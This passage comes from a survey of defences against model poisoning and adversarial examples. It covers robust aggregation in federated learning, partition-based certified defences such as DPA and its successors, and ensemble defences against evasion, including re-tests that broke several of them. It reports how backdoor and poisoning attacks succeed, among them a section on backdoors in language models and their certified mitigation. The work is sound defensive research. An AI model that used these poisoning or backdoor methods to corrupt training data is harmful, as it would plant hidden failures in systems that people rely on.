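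Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed two remedies. One is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, or buckets, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averages of two honest updates vary about 70% as much as single updates, so fewer of them look like outliers. But one malicious client contaminates its whole bucket. With 12 attackers among 50 clients, buckets of two updates give 25 averages, of which at least 13 are clean. Buckets of three give about 17, and the attackers could contaminate 12 of those.

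The other remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent updates, for instance

v ← 0.9 · v + 0.1 · u.

With these weights, random variation from round to round shrinks to about 23% of its former size. An ALIE attacker measures his shift in standard deviations, so the harm he can do shrinks too. The server combines momentum with centred clipping, which limits how far each client can pull the result away from the previous round's:

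v ← v + (1/m) · Σ (vᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖vᵢ − v‖).

Here v is the previous result, vᵢ is client i's running average and τ is the limit. Momentum reduces only random variation, so updates from a user who writes in a different language from everyone else still differ in every round. A phone that the server picks only once has no earlier updates to average.

### The FLPoison benchmark

Papers on aggregation rules usually test a few attacks, each in its own setting. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two datasets, with even and uneven data and with one or several passes of local training per round, which made 2,040 combinations. The table gives averages for some of the defences. The accuracy columns cover eight untargeted attacks on the updates, and the last column covers label flipping and six backdoor attacks. DnC, a defence by the inventors of MinMax, finds the direction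 in which updates vary most and discards the updates furthest out along it.

| Defence | Accuracy, handwritten digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor and label-flip success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% | 59.8% |
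| Bucketing (with Krum) | 38.5% | 41.1% | 63.1% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 17.9% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 46.3% |

Without any attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 71.2% across the defences, so FLTrust lost almost no accuracy to untargeted attacks. Krum averaged only three points better than no defence, and its advantage depended on how the data was distributed. With one pass of local training per round, Krum beat the plain average by 65.8% to 57.4% on evenly distributed data, but lost by 43.9% to 51.1% on uneven data. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues designed for uneven data, came last. This may be due more to the conditions it needs than to the idea itself. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, grouping updates in pairs can contaminate up to 40% of the buckets.

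The defences rank differently against backdoors. Krum, one of the weakest rules against untargeted attacks, let through only 9% of backdoor attacks, while FLTrust let through nearly half. Updates trained on patched pictures are apparently easier to detect by their distance from other updates than by their direction. However, none of these attacks used ALIE's disguise. Baruch and colleagues' backdoor, which did use it, succeeded against Krum 95% of the time.

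Simple attacks did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, BadNets, the original patch-and-relabel backdoor, succeeded 74.2% of the time on average across the defences, compared with 63.3% for the distributed backdoor, 40.5% for the edge-case backdoor and 25.5% for Neurotoxin. Zhang and colleagues think the more elaborate attacks did worse because they have too many settings to tune for each task. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Neurotoxin, which is designed to make a backdoor last after the attackers leave, because the attackers here took part in every round.

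Three untargeted attacks did the most damage on CIFAR-10: random noise, reversing the sign of an honest update, and Fang and colleagues' method. Each lowered average accuracy to between 50% and 54%. Fang and colleagues' method took 97 times as long as normal training. ALIE lowered accuracy only to 70.1%, because its formula produced a very small shift.

Accuracy falls more under some rules than others as the share of attackers grows. On handwritten digits, when that share rose from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by about 35% under Krum and 20% under FLAME, but by only about 1% under FLTrust and DnC. DnC doesn't need trusted data, but *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that it requires the number of attackers, or at least a reliable upper limit, in advance.

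### Newer evaluations

Simulations with 50 equal clients miss problems that arise in small groups of hospitals. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, using the real division between four or six institutions and making each institution the attacker in turn. With four hospitals, one of them the attacker, Krum and Bulyan are unusable because they need at least five and seven clients respectively. The trimmed mean becomes the median because it drops the highest and lowest of the four values. Bucketing is impossible, and the formula for the ALIE attack gives a shift of zero, so the attacker would send the exact average.

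In one of the datasets, which consists of skin lesion photographs, a single centre holds 53.4% of the images. Malkani found that this centre controls the model if the server takes a median weighted by data size, because a client with more than half of the weight decides every median. To separate the harm done by an attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data, he also trained the model without the attacking centre. When the largest centre attacked, the rules that ignored size lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because its data were missing and only 2.3 to 3.8 points to the attack. The rules that depended on weight lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack. Ignoring size is therefore safer, but even a perfect filter can't replace the data of a hospital it excludes.

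The unweighted rules also gave the least influence to the hospital with the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the Swiss hospital, which had 6% of the patients. In the other two datasets, it tended to be the larger institutions, whose data was most important for training the model.

In other recent tests, too, no rule based only on the updates was best everywhere. According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Krum withstood PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10 but failed badly against MinMax and MinSum on a set of clothing pictures. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), two coordinated attackers raised the error under the median and the trimmed mean to the undefended level in a typical run, while Krum recovered. Against single attackers, though, Krum's error was about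 19 in four runs out of five and about 41 in the fifth, because there it had picked an honest client with a poor model. In *LiBRA* (2026), backdoors with a trigger of one or nine pixels succeeded 86% to nearly 100% of the time against the median and the trimmed mean.

Few developers use any of these rules. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and found that 11 list no defence against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer Krum, and two of them also offer Bulyan. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of defences to their complexity, the computation they require and the need for extra infrastructure. Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, they think that most papers overstate the danger. In their tests, several attacks that look strong in idealised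 settings became unreliable or visibly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs under practical conditions.

### Trusted data that the server may not have

FLTrust did better against a backdoor in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a newer test in which ten clients fine-tuned an existing model. With half of the clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 4% of inputs after 50 rounds, though this figure was still rising slowly. With all ten malicious, the backdoor worked on 50%, hardly less than under plain averaging. Every client received a positive trust score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded any of them. It limited the backdoor by shortening the malicious updates and giving them less weight, as with client E.

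*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLTrust can keep working when up to about 60% of clients are malicious, which no rule that relies on an honest majority can do. It also reports that FLTrust degrades badly when clients' data are very uneven.

The main objection to keeping a trusted dataset on the server is that developers often choose federated learning because they can't collect the data. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists a server dataset that matches the task among the unrealistic assumptions of existing defences. In the FLPoison benchmark, the server's data came from the same source as the clients', and the paper attributes FLTrust's success to this. But if a hospital network built its trusted dataset from one city's patients, an honest hospital with a different population could get a low trust score, and the model would learn less from it.

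Researchers have suggested several ways around this. Li and colleagues use a generative model to extend a small set of clean data. *FL-OA* has the server work with an outside organisation that holds suitable data and audits the updates. In *FedGuard*, each client also trains on a small set of examples sent by the server. A poisoned model tends to be less confident about these examples than an honest client's model, so the server can discard it. Jiang and colleagues report that this works even when 90% of clients are malicious. The server still needs clean examples, but fewer of them.

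*EnCAgg* needs no server data, but it assumes that at least two clients are known to be honest. It compares the other updates with theirs and looks for gradual links between them, so that an unusual honest client isn't excluded. It also addresses attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust and then attack together. A rule with a fixed f works badly against them, because a high f discards honest updates in the rounds when they behave honestly and a low f fails when they all attack. A hospital consortium might be able to vouch for two of its members. A phone app's developer could run a few phones of its own, but their data would be another trusted dataset and might not resemble what real users type.

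## Does splitting the data among several models limit poisoning?

Splitting the training data among several models and letting them vote limits what a few poisoned samples can do. The developer doesn't need to recognise the poison or have any trusted data, and a proof covers every kind of poisoned sample, including backdoors and false labels. But on ordinary photographs the proof covers only ten or twenty poisoned samples in a training set of 50,000, and each model learns from so little data that accuracy drops sharply.

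### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, dates from 1996 and was designed to improve accuracy. The developer draws many random subsamples from the training set, trains one model on each, and uses their most common answer. If poisoned examples are rare and the subsamples are small, most of the models are trained without any.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved how much poison such a vote can withstand. They used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and trained 1,000 models on 100 random digits each. If an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 digits, the chance that a subsample contains at least one of them is

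1 − (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 15%.

At worst, every model trained on a poisoned digit switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by about 31 percentage points. The poisoning cannot change an answer with a larger lead. The paper reports that 91.1% of test digits had an answer that was both correct and provably safe against 100 poisoned samples. It puts the figure for differentially private training at 0% under the same attack, even on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s.

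As in randomized smoothing, sampling gives each certificate a small chance of being false, so the chance of at least one false certificate grows as the system answers more queries.

### One sample, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, removed the element of chance. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Compute a number from each training sample, such as the sum of its pixel values. Divide it by the number of parts, k, and use the remainder to choose the sample's part. (Programmers call such a rule a hash.)
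2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If the developer instead assigned samples to the parts in turn, one extra sample near the start could move all the later ones to different parts. Training also has to be repeatable, so the developer sorts the samples within each part and fixes the random seeds. Adding or removing one sample then changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

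Suppose 50 models classify a picture, with 33 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 5 for other classes. The attacker does best by turning "cat" votes into "dog" votes, since each of these narrows the lead by two. After ten changes the vote is 23 to 22 and "cat" still wins. After eleven it is 22 to 23. The certificate for this picture is therefore 10. In general, a winner with n₁ votes stays ahead of a rival with n₂ votes for up to

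r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

changes, where t is 1 if the rival comes first in the list and 0 if it doesn't. The developer calculates r for every rival and takes the smallest. With 32 votes against 12, ten changes would produce a tie at 22, so the certificate is 10 if "cat" comes before "dog" in the list and 9 if it comes after.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the data don't have to be clean when the developer counts the votes. If up to ten of the samples are already poisoned, a certificate of 10 means that the clean data would have produced the same answer. The proof also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. Unlike the guarantees for adversarial training, it holds however strange a poisoned sample looks. But altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because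 the attacker removes the original from one part of the data and may add the new version to another.

### How much poison the certificates cover

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) repeated the DPA tests with the same settings. As with randomized smoothing, certified accuracy counts only correct answers whose certificate is at least the stated size. The road signs are German and come in 43 classes.

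| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 76.9% | 95.8% | 92.1% at 100 samples, 61.8% at 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.2% | 70.2% | 46.4% at 10 samples, 19.4% at 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.8% | 44.3% at 10 samples, 34.0% at 20 |
| Road signs | 50 | 74.5% | 88.8% | 74.2% at 10 samples, 64.1% at 15 |
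| Road signs | 100 | 34.7% | 55.6% | 38.2% at 10 samples, 22.8% at 20 |

Splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates, because even a unanimous vote of k models can withstand at most k/2 changed votes, but it leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts are slightly better against 10 poisoned samples and 250 parts are much better against 20, but clean accuracy is 14 points lower with 250 parts than with 50. Ordinary networks score about 94% on CIFAR-10, so even using 50 parts gives up a lot of accuracy to protect against poisoning of 0.02% of the data.

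DPA still does better than bagging on CIFAR-10. According to Wang and colleagues, bagging's certified accuracy is below 40% at 10 poisoned samples and below 25% at 20, and each of those certificates has a 0.1% chance of being false.

The results are far better if the attacker can change only labels. The developer can then trust the pictures and use all of them, without labels, to teach the models general visual features. Each model uses the labels from its own part just to learn which features go with which class. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version of this scheme kept 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the classifications of at least half of the test pictures could withstand 392 false labels. Splitting seems to hurt mainly because each model has to learn visual features from a few hundred pictures. However, the scheme has no guarantee against clean-label poison, which alters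 the pictures that the developer trusts.

### Overlapping parts and run-off votes

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned sample turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. Finite Aggregation, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, often allows a less pessimistic assumption. The developer cuts the data into k × d small pieces and trains k × d models, each on d of them, so that each model still trains on 1/k of the data and each sample reaches d models. If a sample reaches two models and one of them already votes for "dog", poisoning that sample can win "dog" only one more vote, although it corrupts both models. Finite Aggregation's certificate adds up the damage that the most harmful pieces could do, given how the models voted.

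The gains are modest and require much more training. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on CIFAR-10 with k = 250 took about 3 hours for DPA and 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

Rezaei and colleagues' own improvement to DPA makes use of the models that voted for neither of the top two classes. Suppose 20 of 50 models vote "cat", 16 vote "dog" and the other 14 are split among the remaining classes. Under DPA, two changed votes are enough for a tie. The improved method adds a second round between the top two classes, in which every model votes for whichever it scored higher. If 11 of the 14 score "cat" above "dog", the result is 31 to 19, and a tie takes six changed votes. The attacker could also push "cat" out of the top two in the first round, for example, so the certificate is based on whichever attack needs the fewest changes.

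The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. In the last row, the developer trains 16 models on each part of the data with different random seeds and averages their outputs.

| Method | Models trained | Certified at 10 samples | At 15 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 800 | 51.2% | 37.1% | 22.1% |
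| Averaged models with run-off | 800 | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

A run-off needs no extra training. When there are 15 or more poisoned samples, it does better with 50 models than Finite Aggregation does with 1,600. It can slightly lower clean accuracy, because models that misclassified the image also vote in the second round.

Rezaei and colleagues report a headline gain of 27 points over Finite Aggregation from averaging 32 models per part. This figure looks doubtful because going from 16 to 32 models raises certified accuracy at 20 samples from 27.5% to 47.6% on CIFAR-10, but by less than half a point on road signs.

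### The lethal dose argument

It may be impossible to do much better than these methods without models that learn from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider a task for which even the best learning method needs n clean samples to classify a given input reliably. They conjecture that with N training samples, no defence can tolerate more than some constant times

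N / n

poisoned ones. The intuition is that if N/n samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples contains one of them on average. The learner then can't count on ever seeing enough clean data to understand the task.

The proof covers three simple kinds of task. In one, the pictures are already sorted perfectly by class, and the learner only has to match each group to its label. With 100 classes, that takes on the order of 100 labelled samples, and an attacker who poisons on the order of 1% of the data can defeat any defence.

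If the conjecture is true in general, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer who gives each model n samples can train N/n models, and a lead of L (as a share of the votes) then survives about

½ · L · N/n

changes. For example, 50,000 samples in parts of 1,000 make 50 models, and a vote of 33 to 12 is a lead of 42%, which gives 10.5. The developer can increase this number by collecting more data or by making n smaller. Wang and colleagues did the second by applying stronger automatic distortions to the training pictures, a standard way to get more out of few examples. Models reached the same accuracy with about half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on road signs. The developer could therefore train more models, and the certificates roughly doubled and tripled in size with no loss of accuracy.

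More training data may do more to protect a voting ensemble than a single model. With ten times as much data, the developer can train ten times as many models on parts of the same size, and the ensemble can then withstand about ten times as many poisoned samples. For single language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a larger training set hardly raises the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs.

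The conjecture concerns an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overstates the danger of untargeted poisoning, because the samples that would flip one prediction may not change another. Certified accuracy has the same bias, since it lets the attacker choose a new set of poisoned samples for every test picture. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead calculate how many predictions a single attack can change at once. The difference is small for a single poisoned sample. Using DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy rises from 67.9% to 68.8% when the attacker has to use the same sample against every picture.

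### What happens on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures, which cover 1,000 classes and were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.5% of the test pictures correctly. When the data was split into three parts, the vote was correct on 35.9%, and with 16 parts it was correct on 18.3%. Splitting the data into 16 parts can guarantee an answer against at most eight poisoned samples, which is too little protection to justify losing that much accuracy.

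Computing time was less of a problem. Each model had less to learn, so Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower, and training all 16 took 2.9 hours compared with 5.3 for the single network. But classifying the 50,000 test pictures took nearly six times as long. As a quick way to choose k, the number of parts, they suggest training one small model on 1/k of the data and checking whether its accuracy is acceptable. In their tests, the vote was more accurate than a single such model, but rarely by enough to make the accuracy acceptable if that model's was poor.

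### Poison in every part

An attacker who adds 250 samples to a CIFAR-10 training set poisons only about 0.5% of it. If the developer has split the data into 50 parts, the hash puts five poisoned samples in each part on average. The expected number of parts that receive none is

50 × (49/50)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.3,

so most likely every model has learned from some poison. The largest certificate that 50 models can give is 25, which means that the proof says nothing about any picture. A guarantee against 250 samples would take at least 500 models in complete agreement, with about 100 pictures each. At 1,000 parts, the vote on CIFAR-10 scored only 44.5% even without an attack.

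The attack may still fail, because one poisoned sample is rarely enough to corrupt a model. Wang and Feizi tested this on the small ImageNet pictures with a patch-and-relabel backdoor whose trigger was a black square.

| Trigger | Poisoned samples | Attack success, one model | Attack success, vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-by-16-pixel square | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16-by-16-pixel square | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
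| 16-by-16-pixel square | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Single pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| Single pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

With 1,281 poisoned samples, each of the 16 models sees about 80, which is enough to learn a conspicuous square trigger but too few to learn a single-pixel one. Voting therefore helps against triggers that take many examples to learn, but it barely hinders an attacker who can use an obvious one. The attacks were also simple and not tuned to this defence.

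A developer can hinder an attacker by making the hash unpredictable. If the hash is a plain sum of pixel values, an attacker can adjust a few pixels to send each poisoned sample to a different part. Wang and Feizi multiply the pixel values by random weights before summing them. The certificate holds without this step because it already covers the worst possible placement. But if the weights are secret, 25 poisoned samples will land in only about 20 of 50 parts, because some parts will receive more than one.

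### Certificates from 2026

Even a proof can account for how much poison each model withstands. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels are needed to switch each model to each other class, then find the fewest that would overturn the vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. The usual certificate assumes that one false label can switch a model, so three could force a tie. If each model takes 40 false labels to switch, the attacker needs 120.

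On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained on ten parts of the data and certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more false labels, for the median test picture, than one trained on 1,000 parts with the usual certificate. This suggests that strong guarantees don't need hundreds of tiny parts. So far, the method covers only false labels, and the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have to use a looser bound for networks of ordinary width.

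Ghitu and Wicker adapted the vote to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They distinguish between changing an answer and forcing a particular harmful one. Suppose 50 models vote on the next token, with 26 votes for A, 20 for B and 4 for C. Changing three votes can bring B level with A, but bringing C level with the leader takes 13. If only C is harmful, the useful certificate is therefore about four times as large. In their backdoor tests, voting cut attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. Running all the models for every token is slow, which they describe as an open problem.

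*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to networks of linked items, where one item can affect how a model treats its neighbours. The method puts each link and each label in exactly one part of the data, so a poisoned link or label still affects only one vote.

### Ignoring the model that disagrees

OWASP's simpler advice is to split the training set at random, train a model on each part, and ignore any model whose output deviates from that of the others, since the deviation may indicate poisoning.

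Ignoring the odd one out on a particular input is a sound way to choose an answer. It has the same effect as a majority vote, which is provably robust to a small number of poisoned samples. But disagreement is a poor sign of poisoning on difficult tasks, because clean models often disagree too. In the CIFAR-10 tests with 50 parts, a single model trained on clean data was right only 56% of the time, so on average 22 of the 50 models got a given picture wrong without any attack. A developer who discarded every model that deviated would soon discard them all. Clean models agree more on easy tasks, and when they share features learned from all the pictures. With such features, models trained on 50 parts of the road-sign data were right 96% of the time, so a deviation there would be stronger evidence of poisoning.

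Backdoors are harder to detect by comparing the models' outputs because poisoned models deviate only when the trigger appears, so the developer would have to compare outputs while the system is in use. OWASP's warning that ensembles weaken as the amount of poison grows also applies. If 250 poisoned samples have reached nearly all of the 50 parts and the backdoor has taken hold, the poisoned models give the same wrong answer. A model that escaped the poison would then be the one that deviates, and the developer would ignore it.

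A random split isn't always best, because it spreads poison from a single source over many models. Wang and Feizi describe Temporal Aggregation, which instead trains each model on data from a different period. An attacker who was active only briefly then reaches few models, but one who has been adding poison since the beginning can still reach most of them.

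## Do several models together resist evasion better than one?

Voting limits poisoning because each poisoned sample is used to train only one or a few of the models. In an evasion attack, every model receives the altered picture, so voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. Normally trained models tend to make similar mistakes, and an attacker who knows the ensemble can attack its combined output directly. Combining adversarially trained models seems to help a little. The clearest benefit comes from pairing a robust model with an accurate one, which recovers some of the accuracy on unaltered pictures that adversarial training loses but adds no robustness.

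### Why models fail together

The linear cat classifier shows how developers hope an ensemble will resist evasion. Suppose ten such classifiers each give a picture a score of +0.5, meaning "cat", and the signs of their weights are unrelated. An attack of 8/255 can lower any one score by 0.96, which changes the result to "dog". Averaging the ten scores partly cancels the weights for each colour value, so the best attack lowers the average by only about 0.24 and the ensemble still classifies the picture as "cat". But if all ten classifiers have the same weights, nothing cancels and the average falls by 0.96.

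An adversarial example computed for one network often fools others trained on the same task, which researchers call transferability. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured it on ImageNet in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, using a one-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 16/256 of its range. Inception v3, a standard network, misclassified 22% of clean pictures, 70% of pictures altered to fool it, and 42–44% of pictures altered to fool either of two other standard networks.

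### Attacking the combined output

Transfer is incomplete, so a vote gives some protection against an attacker who targets only one member. An attacker with access to every member has no need to rely on transfer. The ensemble is just a larger model,

F(x) = (1/M) · [ f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x) ],

where each f is one model's scores or probabilities, and PGD works on F as it does on any other model. It takes about M times the computation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, averaged ten ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. The ensemble was more robust than its members at every attack strength, but at 8/255 its accuracy was still about 0%.

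An attacker can defeat an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities by fooling only a minority of them. Suppose three models classify a picture of a cat as either "cat" or "dog", and give "cat" probabilities of 55%, 55% and 2%. Two of the three answer "cat", but the averages are 37% for "cat" and 63% for "dog", so the ensemble answers "dog". Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, found that real ensembles can fail this way, and designed an attack that keeps adjusting how strongly it targets each member.

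Mixing different kinds of defence doesn't help much either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations. The first compares a network's outputs on the original picture, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours, and rejects the picture if they differ too much. The second combines a general classifier with specialists for subsets of the classes. The third rejects a picture if any of three unrelated detectors flags it. To fool all the specialists at once, the attack minimises

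‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*),

where x′ is the altered picture, y* is the class the attacker wants, J is a penalty that shrinks as model Fⱼ moves towards y*, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

| Combination | Data | Average L2 change needed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and fewer colours | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Smoothing and fewer colours | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
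| Generalist and specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

All three combinations failed, although the attacker had to change the pictures more. A change of 0.18, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, is less than one brightness level per value. For the digits, reducing the colours alone already required a change of 3.86, so that component provided most of the extra protection. Transferability partly explains the third result. Examples made to evade either of two detectors also evaded the remaining one more than 90% of the time, though the rates for the other pairings were only 18–51%.

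### Training the models to differ

When models make similar mistakes, a developer can train them to make different ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduced ADP, which rewards the models for assigning different probabilities to the wrong classes while agreeing on the right one. *DVERGE* (2020) trains each model on adversarial examples computed for the others. *TRS* (2021) pushes the models' gradients in different directions and keeps the loss smooth.

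The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, or about 2.5 and 5 brightness levels. Both are easier to defend against than the usual budget of eight levels. The re-tests are from *TRS*.

| Method | Original claim, 0.01 | Original claim, 0.02 | Re-test, 0.01 | Re-test, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% | 30.4% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| DVERGE, three models | 37.4% | 10.2% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
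| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% | – | – |

ADP's claim failed because the original attack was too short. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that the attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε. A colour value that starts at −ε can therefore get no further than 0, even if the attack requires +ε. This may also explain why, in the original results, PGD did worse from a random starting point than from the unaltered picture.

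The same paper re-tested an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, in which each network learns to answer a different yes-or-no question about the classes. Accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. One warning sign was a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture grey. The reported figures were too high because a chain of logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable.

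DVERGE's figures held up in the re-test, and they improve with more members. Eight models score 56.5% at 0.01 and 26.3% at 0.02. But DVERGE isn't very robust, even though it reduces transfer. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) found that each of three DVERGE models withstood about 87% of the attacks computed for the others but none of those computed for itself. When Yu and colleagues attacked a range of ensemble defences, including all three in the table, most had accuracy at or near 0% within a budget of 0.02.

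Adding adversarial training to three DVERGE models raises their accuracy against perturbations of size 0.02 from 10.2% to 59.1%, so most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. Clean accuracy falls from 91.3% to 81.4%, as it usually does with adversarial training.

### Picking a model at random

An ensemble can also choose one member at random for each input, so the attacker doesn't know which model will classify it. This takes no more computation per input than a single model. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed a version with two networks, the first trained adversarially and the second trained on attacks against the first. It seemed to add about 15 points of robust accuracy.

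Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the test was flawed because the usual attack follows the gradient of the average loss, which can point between two decision boundaries and reach neither. Suppose an image lies 0.8 from each of two models' boundaries, which meet at right angles, and the attacker may move it by 1 in total. A move straight towards one boundary crosses it and fools the ensemble whenever it picks that model. A diagonal move covers only 0.71 towards each boundary, so it fools neither model.

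The paper's own attack goes through the ensemble's models one at a time and keeps a change to the input only if it doesn't raise the ensemble's expected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of the adversarially trained network alone. The same happened with five network designs and on four datasets. The accuracy of an ensemble that picks one of three DVERGE models at random fell from 43.4% to 14.9%.

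The ensemble lost accuracy because it was tuned against the weaker attack and picked the robust network only about 90% of the time. If the other network fails on every attacked picture, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 45.7%, or about 41%. The best policy was to pick the robust network every time. Adding random restarts to strengthen the old attack would not have revealed this, because measured accuracy rose slightly, to 63%.

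### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble out of a single network. It works as follows:

1. Copy the picture at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, add noise and small random shifts, and feed the network all the copies at once.
2. Attach a simple classifier to each intermediate layer. An attack on the network's final answer leaves most of the earlier layers' answers correct.
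3. Combine the classifiers with a rule called CrossMax. From each classifier's scores, subtract its highest score. Then, for each class, subtract the highest score that any classifier gives it, and use the third-highest of the results.

The last step prevents one overconfident classifier from deciding the result. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best versions reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with it. The results with adversarial training would have been records.

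Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code and attacked it with known techniques. Each row from PGD down adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
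| Attack computed on a copy with plain averaging | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The random noise made the loss vary between runs, and CrossMax hid the useful gradients. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gave the attacker a smoother model, and the images made by attacking it also fooled the original defence. The defence had seemed trustworthy partly because attacks on it produced recognisable images of the target class, as they often do with robust models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such images do not prove robustness.

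Their first version also contained an error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. This bug produced a reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) documented it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The table is from the corrected version.

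When Fort attacked a stronger model, with classifiers on all 54 layers, the model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This preliminary figure is well below the 32% average for adversarially trained models on RobustBench. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. At a lecture, the audience agreed with the model's wrong answers on two attacked pictures, but two pictures and a short list of possible answers are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions behind the 72% and 78% claims, which were not public. Given the results for the public version, there is little reason to rely on either figure.

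### Borrowing attacks from other models

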